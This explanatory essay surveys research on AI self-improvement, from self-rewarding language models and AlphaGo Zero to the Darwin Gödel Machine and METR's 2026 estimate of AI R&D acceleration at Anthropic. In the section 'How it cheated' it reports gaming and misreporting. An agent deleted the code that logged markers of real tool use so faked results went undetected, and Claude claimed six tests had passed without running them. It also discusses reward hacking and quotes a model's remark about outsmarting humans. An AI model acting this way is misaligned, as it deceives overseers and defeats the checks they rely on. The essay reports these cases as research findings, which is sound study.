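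### Judging answers that have no key

Most writing and advice can't be checked by calculation. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to get around this by having a model grade its own replies. They first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B model on 3,200 human-written examples of good replies and 1,630 examples of how to grade. The model then wrote four replies to each new request and gave each a score out of five. Training made replies like the highest-scoring one more likely and replies like the lowest-scoring one less likely. The new model repeated the process.

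GPT-4 then compared each version's replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model at the time. The first row shows the model before it trained on its own grades.

| Version | Replies preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's | Agreement with human rankings when grading | Average reply length (first version = 1) | Score on school mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1.0 | 60.27% |
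| 2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1.4 | 59.29% |
| 3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2.3 | 57.70% |

The model's replies did twice as well after two rounds of training on its own grades, and its grading improved slightly without any new grading examples. Recursive self-improvement requires this pattern, because a better grader can provide better training for the next version. But most of the improvement in grading came earlier, when training on examples based on human rankings raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-training added another three percentage points.

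The replies also became more than twice as long, and both GPT-4 and human readers may mistake length for quality. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether reward hacking played a part. In small blind comparisons, they too preferred the later versions, but that doesn't rule out a bias towards longer replies. The model got better at writing replies that judges like but slightly worse at mathematics, so it hadn't become more capable across the board.

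Yuan and colleagues stopped at the third version and expected the gains to level off eventually. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), models judged their own replies in two different ways, and with both methods the models' length-adjusted scores fell in the third round. Every round used the same requests, so fresh ones might have helped.

A model often makes related mistakes when it writes answers and when it judges them. A survey by Chen and colleagues describes work by Tan and others showing that rewards based on a model's confidence give too much credit to its confident mistakes. Using a separate model as the judge avoids some of this, but with enough training a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of any imperfect judge. Gao and colleagues found that as a model is optimized further against a learned judge, the real quality of its answers peaks and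 then declines, while its score keeps rising.

Revising answers without training has similar limits. Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new content per round fell by 55%, and the models increasingly just reworded what they had. A single outside check in the third round got them making progress again. Finding errors isn't the only difficulty, since Zhang and colleagues note that models don't always fix a mistake even when someone points it out.

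### Do gains in mathematics and code carry over?

An AI that trains itself to do competition mathematics will be much more dangerous and useful if it also gets better at other things. There was some early evidence that gains carry over. After ReST-EM training, PaLM 2 showed no major losses on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks, and the version trained on mathematics did better than the original when it reasoned step by step. That version also beat every other model in the comparison except GPT-4 on a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, which it had not trained on.

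These tasks are still fairly close to the training problems. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the reasoning that models learn from checkable problems helps much less with general question answering than with other checkable problems. Even within mathematics, a model may learn shortcuts. On some problems that require finding the best of many combinations, the improvement came from superficial rules of thumb. Studies may disagree partly because they start with different models, since a model that already knows a lot about the target task can show a large gain after very little training.

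Self-training could plausibly make models much better at the parts of AI research that a quick experiment can check. It is harder to tell in advance whether an idea deserves months of work and thousands of chips. In SoundnessBench, a test that Chen and colleagues discuss, twelve frontier models judged 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. The models were consistently too optimistic compared with the human reviewers. A model that trained on its own judgements of research ideas would therefore be rewarded for too many bad ones.

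## Can a system that sets its own problems go further?

ReST-EM may have stopped improving because it kept training on the same few thousand problems. A system that made up its own problems would never run out. The usual evidence that this can work is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human games, and became far stronger than any person.

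### How AlphaGo Zero improved

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search program. Given a board position, the network assigns a probability to each move and estimates who will win. It starts with random weights, so its first games are nonsense. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Before each move, the search looks ahead 1,600 times, concentrating on moves that the network favours or that have worked out well so far.
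2. The program picks a move according to how often the search explored it. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
3. The training program adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its forecasts closer to the actual results.
4. The new network guides the search in the next games.

Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the quantity to bring down for each position is

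$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a .$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, and $v$ is the network's prediction of $z$. For each move $a$, $\pi_a$ is its share of the search's visits and $p_a$ is the probability the network assigns to it. The second term is the same kind of loss as in pretraining, with the search's choices in place of human text.

AlphaGo Zero improved because its network learned to imitate a search that looked ahead and found better moves than the network could find alone. If the network had trained on its own unaided choices, it would only have copied itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports the difference in Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means about ten-to-one odds of winning. The finished program was rated 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. Each time the network improved, the search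 did too, so the network always had a stronger player to imitate.

In a first run, the program played 4.9 million games in three days and then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It passed the Lee Sedol version's rating of 3,739 within three days but took about 21 days to match the 4,858 rating of Master, the best earlier version. The remaining 19 days added about 330 points.

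This flattening is the opposite of an explosion, though some of it was inevitable, since nobody can play better than perfectly, and Elo points are an arbitrary unit. DeepMind's researchers wrote the search and the training program, and neither changed during the run, so this was weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense. AlphaZero, the successor, used nearly the same method for chess, shogi and Go, and overtook a leading chess program after four hours. About 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated games during those hours, and each of the three games needed a separately trained network.

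### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate with Hanson. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he wrote that Hanson's view relied on accumulated human knowledge to prevent sudden gains. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, and it played better. One laboratory had also built the program with a fairly simple design, whereas he took Hanson to expect that AI would need components from many firms.

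Hanson answered that computer science already had plenty of simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, but that all of them together fell far short of human-level intelligence. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted it was close to the last one needed.

Later developments give some support to both views. Language models handle a huge range of tasks with one fairly simple design, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples.

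### What Go provides for free

Go has exact rules, so a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. The rules also determine the winner without mistakes or extra work. The computer plays against itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is, which keeps the games difficult but winnable. The opponent can make the games harder only by playing better Go, so the harder games are always relevant practice.

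Even so, an opponent with the same weights has the same blind spots. In 2022, researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program built on AlphaGo Zero's methods. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo with odd tactics that amateurs can defend against.

A language model can generate problems as easily as AlphaGo Zero generates games, and for some problems it has a reliable verifier. But it has no natural opponent, so researchers have to design a reward for setting problems of the right difficulty. It also needs outside data to start, because a network with random weights can't write problems.

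### Puzzles that a computer can check

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and solve its own programming puzzles. A puzzle might ask for a program's output, for an input that would produce a given output, or for a program that fits some examples. The model doesn't need to know the answer to a puzzle when it writes one, because running the program in Python supplies it, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game.

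The same model is rewarded both for solving puzzles and for setting them. The reward for setting a puzzle is $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that solve it, except that a puzzle no attempt solves earns nothing. A puzzle solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved in every attempt earns nothing. The only example the model received at the start was a program that returns its input unchanged.

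A Qwen model with 7 billion weights, already specialised in code, raised its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size, which had trained on human-written problems, scored 48.6. Its mathematics score improved most, from 23.9 to 39.1, although every puzzle it trained on was about code. The gain was greater for larger models, rising from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 13.2 with 14 billion. On tests that resembled its puzzles, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones were still improving.

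"Absolute zero" refers only to the problems, since the Qwen models had already read a vast amount of human text and code. Some of the gain probably came from ability they already had. The general-purpose 7-billion-weight model rose from 39.8 to 46.8, about the same as the 46.7 scored by the version its makers had trained in the ordinary way to follow instructions. Learning to set good puzzles also made only a small difference. When Zhao and colleagues let the model write puzzles but trained it only to solve them, the average score fell by 1.4 points.

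The puzzles became more complex during training, but a puzzle can easily look more complex than it is. In one, the comments describe a complicated mathematical transformation, but the code leaves every number unchanged.

A Llama model trained in the same way once wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A stray sentence from a small model is weak evidence that it has such a goal. Zhao and colleagues still took it as a reason for people to keep monitoring the training, even though people no longer need to write the problems.

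### When the model also supplies the answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the computer check as well. Two copies of one model take different roles. The Challenger writes mathematics problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If a share $p$ of the answers agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

$$1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

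less a penalty for repeating itself. A problem that splits the Solver evenly earns the full reward of 1, and one on which nine answers out of ten agree earns 0.2. The Solver then trains on problems where between three and seven answers agreed.

The vote plays the same role as the search in AlphaGo Zero, because the most common answer is usually better than a single attempt. But no rules correct a wrong vote, and the reward steers the Challenger towards problems where the vote is least reliable. A badly worded problem can make the Solver's answers disagree just as a hard one can.

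The main experiments used a Qwen model with 4 billion weights that averaged 42.6 on seven mathematics tests before training. R-Zero raised this by about 6.5 points over three rounds, and the model also improved on general reasoning tests. The fourth round made it worse. Huang, Yu and colleagues also tried a version in which one model played both roles:

| Round | Score, separate models | Training answers correct | Score, one shared model | Training answers correct |
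|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, but the model was still better after the fourth round than at the start. The accuracy figures depend on which outside model marks the answers. Google's Gemini marked 49% of the third round's answers as correct, while GPT-4o, using a different sample, marked 63% as correct. Accuracy fell steeply by both measures. Chengsong Huang, the lead author, told VentureBeat that the work was a proof of concept and acknowledged that the decline was a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

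Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline, however. A model with 0.6 billion weights began to get worse after the first round, when 71% of its training answers were right, yet the 4-billion-weight model kept improving until only 49% of its answers were right. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that model collapse plays a part. Models of every size they tested eventually declined, though larger ones took longer to start.

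The choice of problems may matter more than the reward for answers. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested the two separately on Python puzzles. A strict filter on which puzzles entered training kept it stable under every reward tried, including one for the solver agreeing with itself, and no reward kept it stable without the filter. Giving the puzzle-setter access to the true answers made things worse when the solver was rewarded for agreement, because clean puzzles helped the solver settle faster on answers that were consistent but wrong. R-Zero also filters its problems, but it uses the Solver's own votes to do so.

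### Proofs, where the verifier is perfect

In formal mathematics, statements and proofs are written in a language such as Lean, and a program checks each step. If the program accepts a proof, the proof is right. AlphaProof, which adapted AlphaZero's approach to Lean, is the best-known system to use this. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems that weren't about geometry, including the contest's hardest. Together with a separate geometry program, it earned a silver medallist's score. It took days on some problems, while students have nine hours for all six. People also translated the problems into Lean for it.

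For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof worked on many variations written by a fixed language model and trained on the ones it could prove. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model that writes the problems should learn too, and ran self-play for much longer than earlier studies had.

The experiment started with 3,323 target problems in Lean, which software had translated from human sources, and a proving model with 7 billion weights. In each round, one copy of the model wrote an easier, related problem for every target still unsolved. Another copy made eight attempts at each target and each new problem. A third, the Guide, scored the new problems for relevance and clarity. The writer's reward was this score multiplied by a reward for difficulty.

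After 200 rounds of self-play, the 7-billion-weight model had solved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion weights. But the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at any target it hadn't yet solved, while the large one had made only four. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets is a fairer comparison. It left 1,346 of them unsolved, and self-play eventually solved almost 10% of those. Solving them is better evidence of new ability than a higher score on problems the model could already sometimes solve.

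Bailey and colleagues also fitted a curve to the results and estimated that, with unlimited computing power, their method would solve about 67% of the targets. Self-play has no limit in principle, but this run appeared to be heading for one. However, some of the remaining problems may be mistranslated and impossible to prove.

### Do the problems stay worth solving?

A proof checker doesn't measure whether a theorem was worth proving. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the writer produced far more problems that the solver could learn from, judging by their difficulty. But more than 80% of them had conclusions of the form "this or that or the other", compared with under 10% of the human problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The extra problems didn't help with the targets. When the writer wasn't given the targets either, its problems were still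 hard, but self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Keeping the writer fixed, as AlphaProof did, avoided this, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the writer produced and had less and less to learn from them.

The Guide worked, but it relied a good deal on human work. Bailey and colleagues read generated problems during a long trial run, noted what was wrong with them and rewrote the Guide's instructions so that it would give such problems lower scores. The Guide itself did not learn. They expect the hardest targets to require a Guide that learns, because the most useful practice problems will change as the solver improves. This raises again the difficulty of a verifier that has to improve along with the system it judges.

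Other work found that the problems a system sets itself can lose variety unnoticed. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), a system may avoid repeating itself within one batch but return to the same problems in later rounds, or write problems that look different but require the same reasoning. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that variety stagnates early in training, and that the usual comparisons of wording don't detect this. Keeping the problems varied raised the average score of a solver with 8 billion weights by 4.4 points, with the largest gains on competition mathematics. So some of the early plateaus came from poor practice material, not from a limit on what the model could learn.

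### Which tasks allow this?

Self-play suits tasks where a computer can create a new problem and check the answer, such as board games, formal proofs and small self-contained programs. In their survey, Chen and colleagues note that self-play with a formal verifier can go on indefinitely without ever accepting a false improvement. But the system can still spend that time proving pointless theorems. This problem doesn't arise in Go, because the only aim is to win, but someone has to decide which theorems or programs are useful.

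A system can also invent any number of questions about medicine, politics or running a business, but the answers have to come from patients, voters or customers. It could practise in a simulation, but it would also learn the simulation's errors. Only people or other models can judge writing and persuasion, and a system can learn to exploit those judges.

AI research falls between these cases. A system can check a new training method by trying it, but each trial takes far more time and computing than a game of Go. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games had been a one-hour experiment, 10,000 machines would have needed about four months to run them, and many important experiments use many chips for much longer than an hour. The system would also have to choose experiments whose results still hold for large models, which a small trial doesn't check.

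## Can AI systems improve the code and tools they run on?

AI systems can already rewrite the scaffold around a language model and make it much better at some tasks. They can also speed up the programs that train new models. Researchers have some evidence that a rewritten system becomes better at rewriting, but no experiment has shown each improvement leading to the next without the gains shrinking.

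### The Gödel machine

The strictest design for a program that rewrites itself comes from *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003). The machine can change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a second program that searches for proofs, and axioms, or statements it takes as given, about its hardware, code, surroundings and goal. The goal is to maximise a number called utility, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

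The proof searcher tries out rewrites together with possible proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite as soon as it has proved that

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching}).$$

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the machine might find later, so the machine accepts a small improvement only when doing so is worth more than waiting for a larger one. A rewrite can also replace the proof searcher, or even the goal if the machine proves that the new goal is better by the standards of the old one.

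Some of these proofs would be easy. A change that makes part of the proof searcher run twice as fast, for example, is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to install. But Gödel, the logician Schmidhuber named the machine after, showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. So even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to ignore some real improvements. It would also have to ignore any improvement whose benefit it couldn't prove with the time and memory it had.

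Nobody runs a Gödel machine on a language model because nobody can write the proofs it requires. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for running tests, which might help one model and confuse another. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would have to work out from axioms how a model with billions of weights will respond to it on tasks the model hasn't seen. It is much easier to install the tool and count how many tasks the model solves. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable version of Schmidhuber's idea was out of reach until language-model agents became powerful enough.

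### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. It starts with one simple coding agent, which uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round produces a new version of the agent:

1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
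3. The parent makes this improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it passes this first check. The most promising versions may attempt up to 200.
5. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The language models' weights never change. The selection program, the tests and the step in which o1 suggests improvements also stay fixed, so the agent rewrites only part of the system that improves it.

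If a version solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working offspring, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

A version that solves half its tasks gets a weight of 0.5 if it has no offspring and 0.1 if it has four. One that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no offspring gets about 0.05, so weak versions are occasionally chosen to produce offspring. This mattered because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents.

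Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and another 80 on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. They also ran versions of the experiment with one part removed or changed:

| Version of the experiment | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
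| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best-scoring version is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, which includes many tasks that played no part in the search, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The third row is the best evidence on whether the improver got better. The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points when the starting agent made every edit, and by another 11 when improved agents made the edits. The improved agents also broke their own code less often. When they made the edits, 51% of new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did all the editing. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the lead over 28% is probably not luck.

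But the full method cost more than twice as much as a run with the fixed improver, which cost about $10,000. For the same money, the starting agent could have made more than twice as many edits. Those edits might not have closed the gap, because the starting agent's gains tapered off quickly, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a better improver from the effect of higher spending. A swap test of the kind Chen and colleagues recommend would give an early and a late agent the same starting code and budget.

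The changes behind the higher scores were sensible but fairly ordinary. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and replace specific text, where the first version had to overwrite the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, so the higher score came partly from extra computing power. On SWE-bench, the agent scored about as well as the best human-designed, open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked, but below the best private ones.

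These changes also helped some other models. The scaffold developed on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini's from 23% to 33%. The scaffold developed on Polyglot, with o3-mini solving the tasks, helped other models much less. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, so most of its improvements seem to have been specific to o3-mini.

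### How it cheated

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to use the method to fix a fault in the agent. When a conversation grew very long, Claude sometimes made up a tool's results without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

To detect when the model faked tool use, the researchers had the scaffold put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. One version scored 1.67 out of 2 through legitimate changes, such as removing invented results from the text. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent because it had deleted the code that logged the markers, so the model could still invent results without being detected.

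This happened even though the agent had instructions to leave the markers alone and couldn't see the checking code. Cheating was more common when the agent could see that code. The researchers caught it by reading the changes, and they report finding no sign of cheating when they inspected the main coding runs. Reading every change is practical for 80 or 150 versions of a small program, but much harder for a large system that produces thousands.

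### Letting the improver change too

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its practice tasks being the same kind of work as editing its own code. An agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing its own code, but one that practised writing poetry might not. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore put the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program and let the system edit both. The weights, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents stayed fixed.

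Hyperagents did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine on the Polyglot coding benchmark, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full set of tasks. The two systems differed more outside coding. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, the original Darwin Gödel Machine typically scored zero, and a version that people had adapted to the task scored 59%. An existing reviewing program scored 63%. Hyperagents scored 71%, but the 95% interval ran from 59% to 75%, so its lead over the adapted version and the reviewing program is uncertain.

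The starting score of zero is also misleading. The first agent failed because its answers were in the wrong format, and part of the early gain came from learning to format them correctly.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested the improvers directly. They took improvers that had developed on paper reviewing and robotics, froze them, and gave each 50 rounds to produce a better agent for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They measured

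$$\text{imp@50} = \text{score of the best new agent} - \text{score of the starting agent}.$$

The original improver typically produced no gains, and improvers from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced almost none, while those from Hyperagents produced large gains. In a further comparison, nearly all of the benefit came from the improver and hardly any from the task-solving code carried over with it.

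This is stronger evidence that the improver itself got better than the Darwin Gödel Machine's control provided. Hyperagents had learned to keep a memory between rounds and track which changes had worked, both of which help on almost any task. But the first agent's grading answers were in the wrong format as well, so an improver that had already learned to fix formats may have had a head start. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

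Other projects have changed how the search chooses parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how well all of a version's descendants perform as a group. An agent's own test score may be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, because a mediocre programmer can still produce good ones.

### Recursa

In Recursa, a system from the Chinese company Alibaba, the model improves only its written instructions, library of skills and memory of past attempts. Its weights and the scaffold's code stay fixed. In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the system on a fictional law firm with 9,288 files. The system first read the files and wrote notes on where to find things. It then attempted 150 practice tasks, studied its failures and rewrote its skills, keeping an edit only if it fixed failures without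 causing new ones.

For example, one task was to find the latest signed deal with a "no-shop" clause, which stops a seller from looking for other buyers. Before learning, the agent accepted only clauses with that heading and chose the wrong deal. After learning, it also searched for headings such as "Exclusivity", read what each clause restricted, and found a later deal.

A separate set of 100 tasks measured progress. An answer passed only if it met every requirement:

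| Stage | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 30% | 35% |
| After reading the files | 33% | 34% |
| Round 1 | 48% | 46% |
| Round 2 | 55% | 43% |
| Round 3 | 43% | 46% |
| Round 4 | 52% | 39% |
| Round 5 | 48% | 40% |

The main results that Zhu and colleagues report, 55% and 46%, are the best test scores from five rounds. For DeepSeek, choosing the round with the highest practice score would have meant choosing round 5, which scored only 48% on the test. That is still a large gain over 30%. With only 100 test tasks, a few lucky attempts can move the score by several points, so the ups and downs after round 1 may not mean much.

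Recursa therefore shows that a model can learn a good deal from its own mistakes without a stronger model's help. But most of the gain came in the first round and the next four brought no steady improvement, so it doesn't show a process that builds on itself. The model's notes should have made it better at learning as well as at legal research, but any such effect was too small to see in these scores.

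### Faster code for training

A better scaffold helps the model that uses it, while faster training code helps every model a company trains with it, which is closer to the loop in the argument for an intelligence explosion. In their survey, Chen and colleagues list Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve among the systems whose discoveries feed back into AI development.

AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the better ones become the starting point for further changes. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, the basic arithmetic of neural networks. This made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

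The second figure is much smaller than the first because the improved code did only a small part of the work. If a piece of code takes up a share $f$ of the training time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the share of total time saved is

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

With $s=1.23$ and a saving of 1%, $f$ is about 5%, so even making that code infinitely fast would have cut training time by only about 5%. To save much more, AlphaEvolve would have to speed up many other parts of training.

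In one test, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. On average, Claude made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The test measures how much Claude can speed up a small, self-contained program, with running time as the score. This is useful engineering work, and the improvement in less than a year was very large. But the starting program left plenty of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already spent years speeding up the code for the largest training runs. Those runs also use thousands of specialised chips that have to exchange data, and the run has to continue when some chips fail. The test also doesn't require Claude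 to decide what to train or to find a method that produces a better model. The 52-fold result therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its next model 52 times as fast.

The rise from 3 to 52 shows that successive Claude models got better at this kind of work, but not how much the earlier models contributed to the improvement.

### Does one saving pay for the next?

Suppose that Google uses the time freed by a 1% saving for one extra batch of research. It can run about 1% more experiments, and if these turn up 1% more savings than it would otherwise have found, the extra saving is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. That saving pays for a still smaller one, and so on:

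$$1\%+0.01\%+0.0001\%+\dots=\frac{1\%}{1-0.01}\approx 1.01\%.$$

The loop is real, and it could go on forever, but nearly all of the benefit comes from the first saving.

If the first gain is $g$ and each gain causes another that is $r$ times as large, the total approaches $g/(1-r)$ as long as $r$ is below 1. The table starts with a gain of 1% and adds up the gains. Large totals have to be gains in speed rather than time saved, since nobody can save more than 100% of the time.

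| Size of each gain compared with the last ($r$) | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01% | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | None |
| 1.1 | 16% | About 138,000% | None |

If each round's gain is a fixed multiple $r$ of the previous round's, the total grows without limit only if $r$ is at least 1. Loops with $r=0.9$ and $r=1.1$ look fairly similar for the first few rounds, so a short experiment may not be enough to distinguish them.

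The ratio $r$ also depends on how long an improvement stays useful. Google can use faster code in every later training run, so a 1% saving might add 0.01% to the savings found in each of many rounds. Over 100 rounds, that would add another 1% of savings, and $r$ would reach 1. But code tuned for one kind of chip is likely to lose much of its value when the chips or the model's design change.

Progress can be large even when the ratio is low, if new savings keep coming from elsewhere. Sixty-nine separate savings of 1% would halve the training time even if none of them helped to find another. To measure the feedback, you would have to compare what the next round of research produced with what it would have produced without the last improvement.

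The Darwin Gödel Machine's control experiment comes close to such a comparison for a whole run. The total gain on SWE-bench was 19 points with a fixed improver and 30 points when the improver could change, though the second run cost more than twice as much. That suggests much stronger feedback than a 1% saving in training time would give. But we can't tell from the scores whether the ratio was above or below 1, because the remaining tasks get harder and no score can pass 100%.

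## How much is AI speeding up the making of new AI?

AI is probably making Anthropic's models improve a good deal faster than they used to, mostly by helping people rather than by working alone. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR treated the whole company, including its staff, models and chips, as the system that might be improving itself.

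Researchers can run a coding agent's improvement loop twice and let the improver change in only one of the runs. Nobody can run this comparison on Anthropic, because no otherwise identical company builds the same models without AI. METR instead had to compare Anthropic with its own past and work out what had changed.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and put in about as much time as two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also lists data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time, spending on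 AI agents, and which staff were behind which advances. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

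The full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence, and it lists the kinds that were removed: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the details commercially sensitive and said that publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". This is plausible, but outsiders can't judge how much of the missing evidence would have helped a rival. METR wrote that the public now has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also pointed out that it could lose access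 to companies in the future if it criticises redactions.

### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If $b_{\text{old}}$ is the number of points a year by which Anthropic's scores rose before October 2025, and $b_{\text{new}}$ the number since then, METR's estimate is

$$\frac{b_{\text{new}}}{b_{\text{old}}}\approx 1.9.$$

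A company that used to gain 10 points a year would now gain 19, which is nearly two years of progress at the old rate.

The estimate includes models that Anthropic has built but not released. METR could place these on the same timeline as the others by using the day most employees got access to them. The Indian Express reports that three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it had data from newer models.

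The newer models matter because a single big jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose a company normally gains 10 points a year. If one model adds an extra 10 points and the old pace then resumes, the company will have gained 20 points after a year, the same as if its pace had doubled. After two years, it will have gained 30 points with the jump and 40 with the doubled pace. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was such a jump and that nothing else had changed. The later internal models make a lasting change more likely, though a few months of extra data aren't enough to be sure.

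METR's main estimate is also sensitive to how the analysis is done. These are the main figures:

| Speed-up of progress | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | Anthropic's estimate, without the newest internal models |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate, with those models |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval around the main estimate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The range of results from other choices in the analysis |
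| 1.4 | METR's estimate when it included models from all developers |
| 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not surprise METR, given everything it saw |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumptions used to turn test results into a score.

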